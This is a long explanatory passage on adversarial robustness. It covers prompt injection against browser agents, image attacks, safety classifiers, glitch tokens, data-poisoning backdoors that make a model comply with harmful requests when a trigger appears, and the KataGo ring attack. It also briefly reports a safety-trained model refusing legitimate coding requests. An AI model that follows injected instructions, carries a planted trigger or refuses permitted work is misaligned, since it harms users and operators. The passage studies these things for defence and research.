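In the cases above, the attacker writes the prompt. An agent, a language model that can take actions through other software, also reads text from strangers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a browser agent that views web pages and clicks and types as its user would. If a page contains an instruction to send the user's files to someone, the agent may carry it out.

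TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions with higher priority, such as those of the company that built the service. In an indirect injection, the injected instructions are in material that a tool supplies to the model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a large public competition in indirect injection, list emails, documents and code repositories among the material that exposes agents to it.

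The weakness arises because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. A well-written program, by contrast, sends a database its commands and data separately, so the database never executes a customer's name as a command. Developers add markers to show which part of the model's input came from the user and which from a web page, but the network processes the markers with the same weights as everything else. Only training makes the network treat the parts differently, and what it learns can fail on unusual inputs.

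A rule against obeying any instruction in a document wouldn't work, because a user may ask an agent to install a program by following its manual. The agent then has to obey instructions that a stranger wrote, and work out which of them serve the user's request. An instruction in the manual to change a security setting might be a necessary step or an attack.

Prompt injection is easier to score than harmful conversation because a tester can check whether the agent sent the file or made the payment, instead of judging whether a reply was harmful.

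### Pictures as input

Many language models also accept pictures, so an attacker can return to continuous search, adjusting pixels instead of choosing between tokens. One part of the network converts the picture into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the text embeddings. The attacker can choose a reply, calculate how each pixel affects the reply's probability, and use PGD to raise that probability in small steps.

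A picture can also produce a wider range of internal states than text can. Each text token has one of the roughly 50,000 embeddings in the vocabulary, but the vectors from a picture can take values that match no token. Refusal training based mainly on written requests might not cover such inputs, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation.

This direct approach requires the model's weights, but an attacker without them can optimise a picture on a substitute model and try it on the target. The 2025 survey of reasoning models cites M-Attack, a method that optimises pictures for this purpose. Laboratories' standard image tests may not measure this weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports generally better results than for the previous model on disallowed requests that combine text with images, but those tests measure whether the model recognises a harmful request,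 not whether it resists a picture whose pixels an attacker has optimised.

### Adversarial training and ranked instructions

Adversarial training for language models needs inputs that make the current model fail. PGD can't easily provide them, so OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI used as much computation for GPT-Red as for some of its largest post-training runs, and used the attacker in training its public models.

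Developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions normally take priority over the user's, and text from a web page or another tool has the least authority. During training, developers give the model conflicting instructions from these sources and reward it for following the one that should take priority. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions. The ranking is still learned behavior, and it doesn't separate instructions from data the way a database does.

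The laboratories' results for indirect injection improved greatly in 2026. The first two rows of the table count individual attempts. The other rows, from tests by the security company Gray Swan, give the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Test | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, per attempt | 3.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own, per attempt | 0.21 |
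| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0 |

The Claude figures come from The Decoder's report on Anthropic's results. They may not be directly comparable with OpenAI's, since the two companies could have used different attacks and safeguards.

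GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell by a factor of about 18 in OpenAI's own test but only by a factor of about three in Gray Swan's. The internal test uses attacks from GPT-Red, and OpenAI used the same approach to train the model. Image researchers had the same problem when they tested PGD-trained networks with PGD. Gray Swan's result is therefore better evidence that the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attackers. OpenAI's jailbreak tests have a similar limitation because their prompts were designed to defeat the refusals of earlier GPT models. To check for generalisation, OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and it reports high refusal rates for Astra.

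Repeated attempts matter because an attacker needs only one success. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1%. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, 16 attempts would have given a 95% chance of at least one success, so some scenarios evidently resisted repeated attacks while others failed quickly. Success rates also depend on the setting, as the same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

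Claude Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. That result would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.3% even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks. Attackers also choose the scenarios that work. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Classifiers around the model

A developer can also check a model's input and output with separate classifiers, which block a harmful exchange even when the model fails to refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one for prompts and another for replies. For a prompt of 500 tokens and a reply of 1,000, the classifiers read 1,500 tokens between them but generate only one. A classifier that wrote out its reasoning first would need more compute, because it would generate many tokens for every decision.

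Checking the prompt and reply separately can miss harm that appears only when they are read together, such as a list of quantities that makes sense only as an answer to a dangerous question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore tests classifiers that evaluate the whole exchange. Its final system first applies a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the main model's internal activity and adds little computation. Only suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which requires more computation. Of the four systems tested, this one had the fewest serious vulnerabilities per thousand test queries and used the least computation. The researchers considered its refusal rate on real traffic acceptable. Testers attacked the systems in separate campaigns, so differences in their skill and effort may have affected the comparison.

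In outside testing described in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model with its biology classifiers turned off rarely refused requests in one test of biological misuse. Earlier models had refused such requests without classifiers. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the test, and every version with the full production safeguards had also refused them all. Refusals can therefore weaken from one model to the next, and in this case the classifiers compensated.

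Automated adaptive testing, as in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), still finds some attacks that work on leading models. Published defences have generally been weaker under such testing than in their original evaluations.

### The cost of reasoning and refusing

A model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to detect that a sentence is irrelevant or that an instruction came from the wrong source. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests this with sums and harder maths problems. The attacker writes in a section of the prompt that is marked for the model to ignore, trying, for instance, to make it answer "42" to every problem. Success is easy to measure because the correct answer is known. The 2025 survey reports clear but uneven gains for reasoning models over others in a separate test of whether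 models keep to a developer's instructions.

Attackers can also make a reasoning model generate more text, so that the operator pays for extra computation even though the answer may still be correct. The irrelevant sentences that Rajeev and colleagues tested more than doubled the length of R1's answer in 16.2% of cases and that of OpenAI's o1 in 9.9%. Some of this may be ordinary variation, since a reasoning model's answers differ in length from one run to the next. A stronger attack, which Rajeev and colleagues cite, hid demanding but harmless puzzles in documents that a model consulted and increased the number of tokens it generated by up to 46 times.

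Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable replies to single harmful prompts somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures, handling harmful requests more safely and refusing fewer harmless ones. Better training can therefore reduce both kinds of error, at least on the requests that the developer tests.

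## Inputs that exploit how the network was trained

Gradient descent corrects a network only on the inputs that occur in training. The network's response to any other kind of input stays more or less arbitrary, and if someone adds false examples to the data, the network learns from them as it does from the rest. An under-trained token, a planted trigger or a board position that a game program never practised causes no errors until it appears in an input. Non-robust features also come from the training data, but a network relies on them all the time for ordinary pictures.

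### Tokens that hardly occur in the training text

Developers usually build a language model's vocabulary before they train the model, and often from different text. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. This is how the username "SolidGoldMagikarp" became a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary, which also contains "GoldMagikarp" because intermediate tokens are kept. The tokenizer produces these tokens whenever someone types the matching strings, even if those strings rarely appeared in the model's training text.

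Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such tokens by accident when they grouped the tokens of the early GPT models into clusters with similar embeddings and looked up the token closest to the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings kept coming up, and their embeddings were close to the average of all 50,257. ChatGPT repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and "TheNitromeFan" as "182".

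Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that the model got wrong. ChatGPT also failed to repeat 374 of them. About 241 of these were merely confusing, often word fragments that ChatGPT completed, as when it repeated "ysics" as "physics". GPT-3 responded more strangely to the other 133 or so, saying that it couldn't hear the user, spelling out unrelated words, or producing insults. Its answers also varied between runs at a setting that should have made them identical. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several candidates for the next token were nearly tied, so tiny rounding errors decided between them. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT.

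Readers commenting on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. Their names would have appeared often in the text used to build the vocabulary, but a filter that removed posts without real content would have kept them out of the training text. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. The reply "182" is consistent with this explanation but also suggests that the filter missed some posts, since a model that had never seen the name would not have learned to treat it as a number.

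The effect on the network differs between its input and output sides. A token's input embedding changes only when the token occurs in the training text, apart from weight decay, a rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step. An absent token's embedding therefore stays near its random starting value or shrinks towards zero, and the later layers never learn to use it. On the output side, every token has a vector w_j, and the network computes its score by multiplying w_j with the last internal state, h. Each training step changes all of these vectors:

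w_j ← w_j − η (p_j − t_j) h

Here η is the step size, p_j is the probability that the network gave to token j, and t_j is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token. For a token that never comes next, t_j is always 0, so every step pushes its vector away from h. Over a whole training run, the absent tokens all drift in much the same direction and end up with very low scores. A model can therefore fail to repeat such a token even when the prompt contains it. (Models also go wrong after repeating an ordinary token many times, but that failure comes from reading their own output.)

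### Finding them from the weights

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned both effects into a detector. If a model has separate tables for input and output, they rank its tokens by the length of the input embedding, because a short one has probably had little training. Some models use one table for both purposes. For those, Land and Bartolo take tokens that almost certainly never occurred, such as unused placeholders, average their output vectors into a reference u, and compute for every other token

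C = 1 − (w · u) / (‖w‖ ‖u‖)

C is 0 if w points in the same direction as u and 1 if the two are at right angles, so a low value is suspicious. They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that make the model very likely to repeat an ordinary token. If a tested token's probability stays below 1%, they count it as confirmed.

The researchers checked the ranking on OLMo, whose developers have published its training data. The indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. A test of all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of these were in the top 2% of the ranking.

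Their counts also support the explanation that the cause is a mismatch between vocabulary and training text. "SolidGoldMagikarp" wasn't among the confirmed tokens in GPT-2, but it was in GPT-J and Phi-2, which other developers trained on different text with GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-J had 200 confirmed tokens and Phi-2 had 103, compared with 67 for the larger of the two GPT-2 models tested. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers built its vocabulary from its training data, had only 10. OLMo reuses that vocabulary with different training text and had more than 170. The models in each group differ in other ways too, but they share a vocabulary, so the strings themselves can't be the problem.

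In most of the models, the confirmed tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. An attacker could use them to push a model outside the inputs that its safety training covered, and an agent might encounter one by chance in a web page or a database.

### Recent models and repairs

Newer models still have faulty tokens, but the number found depends on the test. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) asks a model to repeat a token, spell it and give its length. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same three tasks for every token in their vocabularies, and counted a token as faulty if the model failed any of them. By that standard, 11.86% of the vocabulary is faulty in Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open-weight model, and 17.17% in Llama 3.1 8B. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 faulty tokens in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of a vocabulary of the same size.

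The spelling and counting tasks probably explain much of that gap. A language model receives a token as a single unit and has to learn its letters indirectly, so it may miscount the letters of a token it has processed millions of times. The higher figures are therefore a poor estimate of how many tokens lack training. Tang and colleagues also write that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they tested neither model and cite only a developers' forum and one other outside report.

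One example is a token for "fortawesome". When a user asked about it, the model described a game about building forts. When the user put a space after "fort", the tokenizer produced two ordinary tokens and the model correctly described a library of icons. So the model had learned about the library but couldn't retrieve that information from the single token.

This suggests a way to repair the fault without changing the network, by splitting the string into smaller tokens that the model was trained on. Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that produce the faulty tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B this repaired about 12,000 tokens and broke about 14,000 good ones, because the tokenizer builds long tokens out of shorter ones. Without the rule for "rastructure", for example, it can no longer form "Infrastructure".

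GlitchPatch, their own method, follows all the rules. For each faulty token, it searches in advance for the split that the model handles best. It makes the replacement only after the tokenizer has finished, so "Infrastructure" stays whole. On average over the ten models, it repaired 85.10% of the faulty tokens, while the best competing method repaired 70.73%. No normal token became faulty. The model still hasn't learned the faulty tokens, but it no longer receives most of them. Developers who haven't yet trained their model have a simpler option: they can build the vocabulary from the training text, as GPT-NeoX's developers did.

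### Triggers planted in the training data

The universal triggers found by Wallace and colleagues exploit shortcuts that networks learn from ordinary training examples. An attacker who can add to the training data can instead create a backdoor, choosing both the trigger and the network's response to it.

Suppose some web pages in a model's training data contain a few lines of ordinary text, then a rare string, then nonsense. Predicting nonsense after that string lowers the model's loss, so gradient descent strengthens the association as it would any other. Because the string occurs nowhere else, no other training data weakens the association. Learning this backdoor also doesn't worsen the model's predictions on ordinary text, so a poisoned model answers normal questions much as a clean one would. Tests made up of such questions miss the backdoor unless one happens to contain the trigger string.

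Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, so large models seemed hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. The rest, all from the two smallest sizes, received about 10 or 40 tokens per weight.

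The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise.

They measured the result by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. If the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the text had visibly degraded and the attack had worked. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size.

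Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The larger model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text but needed no more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned text. If the pattern continues, poisoning will become easier as models grow, because a larger collection of web text gives an attacker more places to put the same 250 documents. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

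### From gibberish to harmful behaviour

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, which is mostly a nuisance, because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. They also trained a subtler change, a switch from English to German, into a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, not on their share of the data. A string that looked similar to the trigger didn't cause the switch, so a tester who tried it would have seen nothing wrong.

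Their fine-tuning experiment came closer to real harm. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but to comply if trigger words followed the request. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when they increased the harmless training data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Anyone can publish a web page, but it is less clear how an attacker would get access to fine-tuning data. Developers often obtain such data from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

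The experiments don't establish that 250 web pages could make a released chatbot help with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't put their poisoned pretrained models through the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and their largest model is far smaller than the leading ones. They also didn't try to plant complicated behaviour, such as an agent that leaks files only under certain conditions, and they leave open whether that would take more examples.

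Attackers can also exploit reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same problem, and training compares each answer's reward with the group average. If two of four answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training then makes every token of an answer more or less likely according to that answer's advantage. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines a version in which several parties contribute answers. A malicious participant submits a correct solution with an unrelated string hidden in the reasoning. The solution scores well because the reward depends mainly on the format and the final answer, so the other participants' models learn the string along with the mathematics.

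### Detecting and removing backdoors

Developers can filter the data before training. Documents that end in random tokens should be easy to catch, since any other language model would assign those tokens a low probability. But an attacker can choose a natural-looking trigger. Souly and colleagues cite attacks that used a sentence structure or a writing style as the trigger, which a filter for strange strings would miss. They also cite an attack in which neither the trigger prompt nor the response appears in the training data.

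After training, a developer can search the model itself for a planted string. The gradient-based ranking of tokens from the previous section could in principle recover one, if the developer correctly guesses the bad behaviour it triggers and looks for text that causes that behaviour on many different prompts. The search may also return triggers that nobody planted, as it did with Wallace and colleagues' networks, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data.

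Souly and colleagues tested whether training the German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps would remove the backdoors. The backdoors weakened slowly. The speed depended in a complicated way on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Slow fading would be expected if the clean text doesn't contain the trigger, because no training step then corrects the response directly, and the association weakens only as the weights change for other reasons.

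Evidence on whether backdoors survive chatbot training is mixed. One study that Souly and colleagues cite found that gibberish backdoors planted during pretraining survived chatbot training in models with up to 7 billion weights. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had planted theirs after pretraining.

### A Go program that practised against itself

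In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and compete for territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to examine possible continuations. Users can set how many positions the search examines per move, measured in "visits". About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

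In self-play, the program always faces an opponent that is trying to beat it, much as in adversarial training, and idealised versions of the method provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, to test whether self-play rules out easy exploits in practice.

The attacker learned much as KataGo had, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and trained only on its own moves. Its tree search ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required the network's outputs but not its weights or gradients. The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game against the finished program, so it first played early versions from KataGo's training history, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more deeply.

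The first successful attacker made KataGo pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules used to train KataGo, a few stray enemy stones were enough to deny it the points for a large area. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this protected version, so they trained a new attacker against it.

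The new attacker was trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo and exploits a deeper flaw. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few channels of layer 26.

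With 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat any human, KataGo lost 97.3% of games to this attacker. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat, so it probably wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. The wins alone don't prove this, because any imperfect player can lose to a stronger one.

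### People repeat the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He was ranked one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. He also won after giving a KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Others later used the method against several other leading programs.

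The computer attacker transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It modelled its opponent as KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies. The contrast suggests that the programs all misjudge rings, but that exploiting the mistake takes somewhat different moves against each one, and a person who understands the idea can adjust to this.

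### Three defences for KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved network, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of this defence and tested two others. The first consisted of nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo until it reliably beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker until it won again or reached a limit on computation. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate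 distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups.

The table gives the attackers' results against each version. The 27% comes from FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work, in *Beyond the Board*.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
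|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3 |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47 |
| December 2023, same defence | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65 |
| December 2023, same defence | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27 |
| December 2023, same defence | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91 |
| May 2024, same defence with new positions | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56 |
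| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42 |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81 |
| After nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4 |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78 |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. Still, a new attacker could beat every version, though deep search sometimes helped a great deal. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as part of its input.

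All the attackers in the arms race still used rings, but they varied the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. A human player finds every variant about equally easy to defend against, whereas KataGo had to learn to defend against each one almost separately. By the end, KataGo beat all eight earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation found another variant that worked at 512 visits.

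The transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolution is the cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never build or attack large rings, because neither side has discovered that they are weak. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, but haven't tested this on KataGo. A hybrid network described in *ResTNet* (2024), with both convolutional and transformer layers, substantially reduced the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44%. According to Tseng and colleagues, that test used ring positions from the original attack, so it doesn't show how the hybrid would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

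Stronger attackers for use in training take a lot of computation to produce. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that finds weaknesses with less computation and without training an attacker. It searches for and collects a varied set of situations in which a multi-agent program fails. Such a collection might supply the variety that KataGo's hand-picked positions lacked.

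KataGo's training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026 but reported no tests against trained attackers in those announcements. An April 2025 entry on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page still describes neural networks in Go as weak at handling very large groups and races to capture. KataGo has since released transformer networks, and the game-analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they misread complicated fights less often. That is encouraging, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer played at the level of top humans and still lost to the ring attack.

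### What more training can repair

More training of the same kind leaves these failures largely in place, because it still lacks the inputs that would correct them. Correcting them depends on whether a developer can supply those inputs.

Under-trained tokens are easy to find and fix. They arise by accident when developers prepare the vocabulary and the training text separately, and every candidate is in the vocabulary, which has at most a few hundred thousand entries. A developer who has the weights can rank all the entries by how under-trained they appear, test the worst, and write training text that contains them.

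Whoever plants a backdoor wants it to stay hidden, and any phrase, style or topic could be the trigger. A developer who knew the trigger could train the model to respond normally to it. Otherwise, they have to rely on training on clean data. If later tests don't reveal a backdoor, they can't tell whether the training removed it or the tests didn't include its trigger.

Nobody planned KataGo's weakness either; it apparently comes from the training method. Finding it took a dedicated opponent and a lot of computation, but it was then public and easy to reproduce. KataGo's developer could generate as many ring positions as he liked, and training on them stopped the known attack. But KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on without learning the general rule, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation.

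## Self-referential statements and language models

Like KataGo with ring-shaped groups of stones, a language model may learn the familiar cases of a problem and miss the general rule. The best-known sentence about its own truth, "This sentence is false," is a paradox, so a model could learn to report a contradiction whenever a sentence's truth seems to depend on itself, without checking whether there is one.

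### No consistent value, two, or exactly one

Most self-reference is harmless. "This sentence has five words" describes its own form, and counting the words shows that it is true. Difficulties arise when a sentence's truth value depends on itself. The liar, "This sentence is false", has no consistent truth value, because if it is true then it is false, and if it is false then it is true. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", can consistently be either true or false, with no basis for choosing one over the other.

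Circular statements can also have exactly one solution. Suppose that three people each make a statement:

- A: "B's statement is true."
- B: "C's statement is false."
- C: "A's statement is false and B's statement is true."

If the letters stand for the truth values of the statements, this gives three equations:

A = B, B = not C, C = (not A) and B

If B is true, the first equation makes A true and the second makes C false. The third equation also makes C false, since A isn't false. If B is false, A is false and C is true, but the third equation makes C false because B is false. So the only solution is that A and B are true and C is false.

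Step-by-step evaluation assigns no values in this system. It starts with every statement marked unknown and gives a statement a value only when known values determine it. A's value depends on B's, and B's depends on C's. C joins two claims with "and", so one false claim would make it false, but both are still unknown. The first round therefore leaves every statement unknown, and later rounds give the same result.

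Guessing the three truth values and repeatedly recalculating them together works little better. If we start with all three false, the values soon repeat every three steps. Seven of the eight possible starting guesses lead into this loop, and the eighth is the solution.

*When Self-Reference Fails to Close* (Bae, 2026) and its revised version, *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested language models on systems like this one. The revised version describes these systems using groundedness, a notion from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. A statement is grounded if evaluation that starts from "unknown" eventually gives it a value. "Snow is white" gets its value from the facts, and "'Snow is white' is true" gets its value one round later. The liar has no solution, the truth-teller has two, and the three statements above together have one, but all of them are ungrounded, so an ungrounded statement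 needn't be a paradox. The pattern of references doesn't show whether a statement is a paradox either, since the liar and the truth-teller both refer only to themselves.

### An early test of harmless self-reference

*I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could handle sentences that describe their own wording. Each of its 200 test examples has one beginning and two possible endings. For example, "The penultimate word in this sentence is" becomes true if it ends with "is" and false if it ends with "sentence". The false ending is tempting because "sentence" is the penultimate word before the ending is added.

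In one task, the researchers checked whether a model gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one. In the other, the model judged whether a finished sentence was true. Guessing would score 50%. In January 2024, GPT-4 scored between 59% and 66% on the second task, depending on the prompt and the scoring method. It was the only model to score consistently above chance. People scored 89% and 93% under two of the scoring methods.

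The human figures come from crowd workers who had good records and had passed a five-question test. Up to ten of them judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the share who chose "true" much like a model's probability. This resembles a majority vote, which usually does better than a typical voter. But the gap of nearly 30 points is too large to be explained by screening the workers and combining their answers.

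Thrush and colleagues also made versions of 95 examples that refer to "the following sentence" instead of "this sentence". Most models did no better on these, so self-reference wasn't the main difficulty. Counting words and finding letters was probably already too hard for them. GPT-4 scored higher without self-reference on every measure, but only one of the differences, about 12 points, was clearly larger than the margin of error. The test is nearly three years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

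### Phantom paradoxes

A phantom paradox is a reported contradiction in statements that can all have consistent truth values. To measure how often models make this mistake, Bae built 144 circular systems in which every statement depends, directly or indirectly, on every other. Of these, 56 have exactly one solution and form the core of the study, 52 have several, and 36 have none.

The prompt allows only two truth values and asks the model to consider every way of assigning them. The model must then classify one statement as "true" or "false" if all solutions agree on it, "underdetermined" if they disagree, and "inconsistent" if there is no solution. These definitions matter because Kripke's theory lets an ungrounded statement have no truth value. A model following that theory might reasonably decline to call A true, but "inconsistent" would still be wrong under the prompt's rules.

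Each core system has two twins with the same solution. A grounded twin replaces some references with fixed truth values, so that no cycle remains. In the example above, replacing B's reference to C with the constant "false" would be enough. B is then true immediately, A becomes true in the next round, and C becomes false in the one after. A constraint twin keeps the logic of the circular system but expresses it as conditions on a set of values, without statements about the truth of other statements.

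The test covered four open models: Gemma 2 (9 billion weights), Llama 3.2 (11 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion). The table shows the percentage of answers that reported a contradiction and the percentage that were correct.

| Model | Circular: contradiction | Circular: correct | Grounded twin: contradiction | Grounded twin: correct | Constraint twin: contradiction | Constraint twin: correct |
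|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.6 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 70.5 | 3.6 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.4 | 16.1 | 43.8 | 37.5 | 23.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.8 | 30.4 | 8.0 | 83.0 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 12.5 | 64.3 | 0.9 | 98.2 | 5.4 | 30.4 |
| Average | 45.3 | 31.9 | 14.3 | 72.3 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

On average, the models wrongly reported a contradiction 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for their grounded twins (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 36.2). Accuracy was 32% on the circular systems and 72% on the grounded twins.

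The average hides large differences between models. The rate of false contradictions rose by 57.1 points for Gemma and 43.8 for the larger Llama. It rose by 11.6 points for both the smaller Llama and Qwen, but the smaller Llama also called nearly half of the grounded twins contradictory, and its increase wasn't statistically significant. Qwen rarely reported a contradiction on either the circular prompts or their grounded twins. Of its 40 failures on circular prompts, 14 were phantom paradoxes and 18 had no readable verdict, usually because the response hit the length limit.

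### Testing other explanations

All four models assigned a higher average probability per token to the circular prompts than to the grounded twins, so unusual wording, which might confuse a model regardless of the logic, probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Bae also compared circular systems with grounded variants to which each model assigned about the same probability, and the gap was 37.1 points. This control adds less than it seems to, because in 159 of the 171 cases where a match existed, the matched variant was the grounded twin itself.

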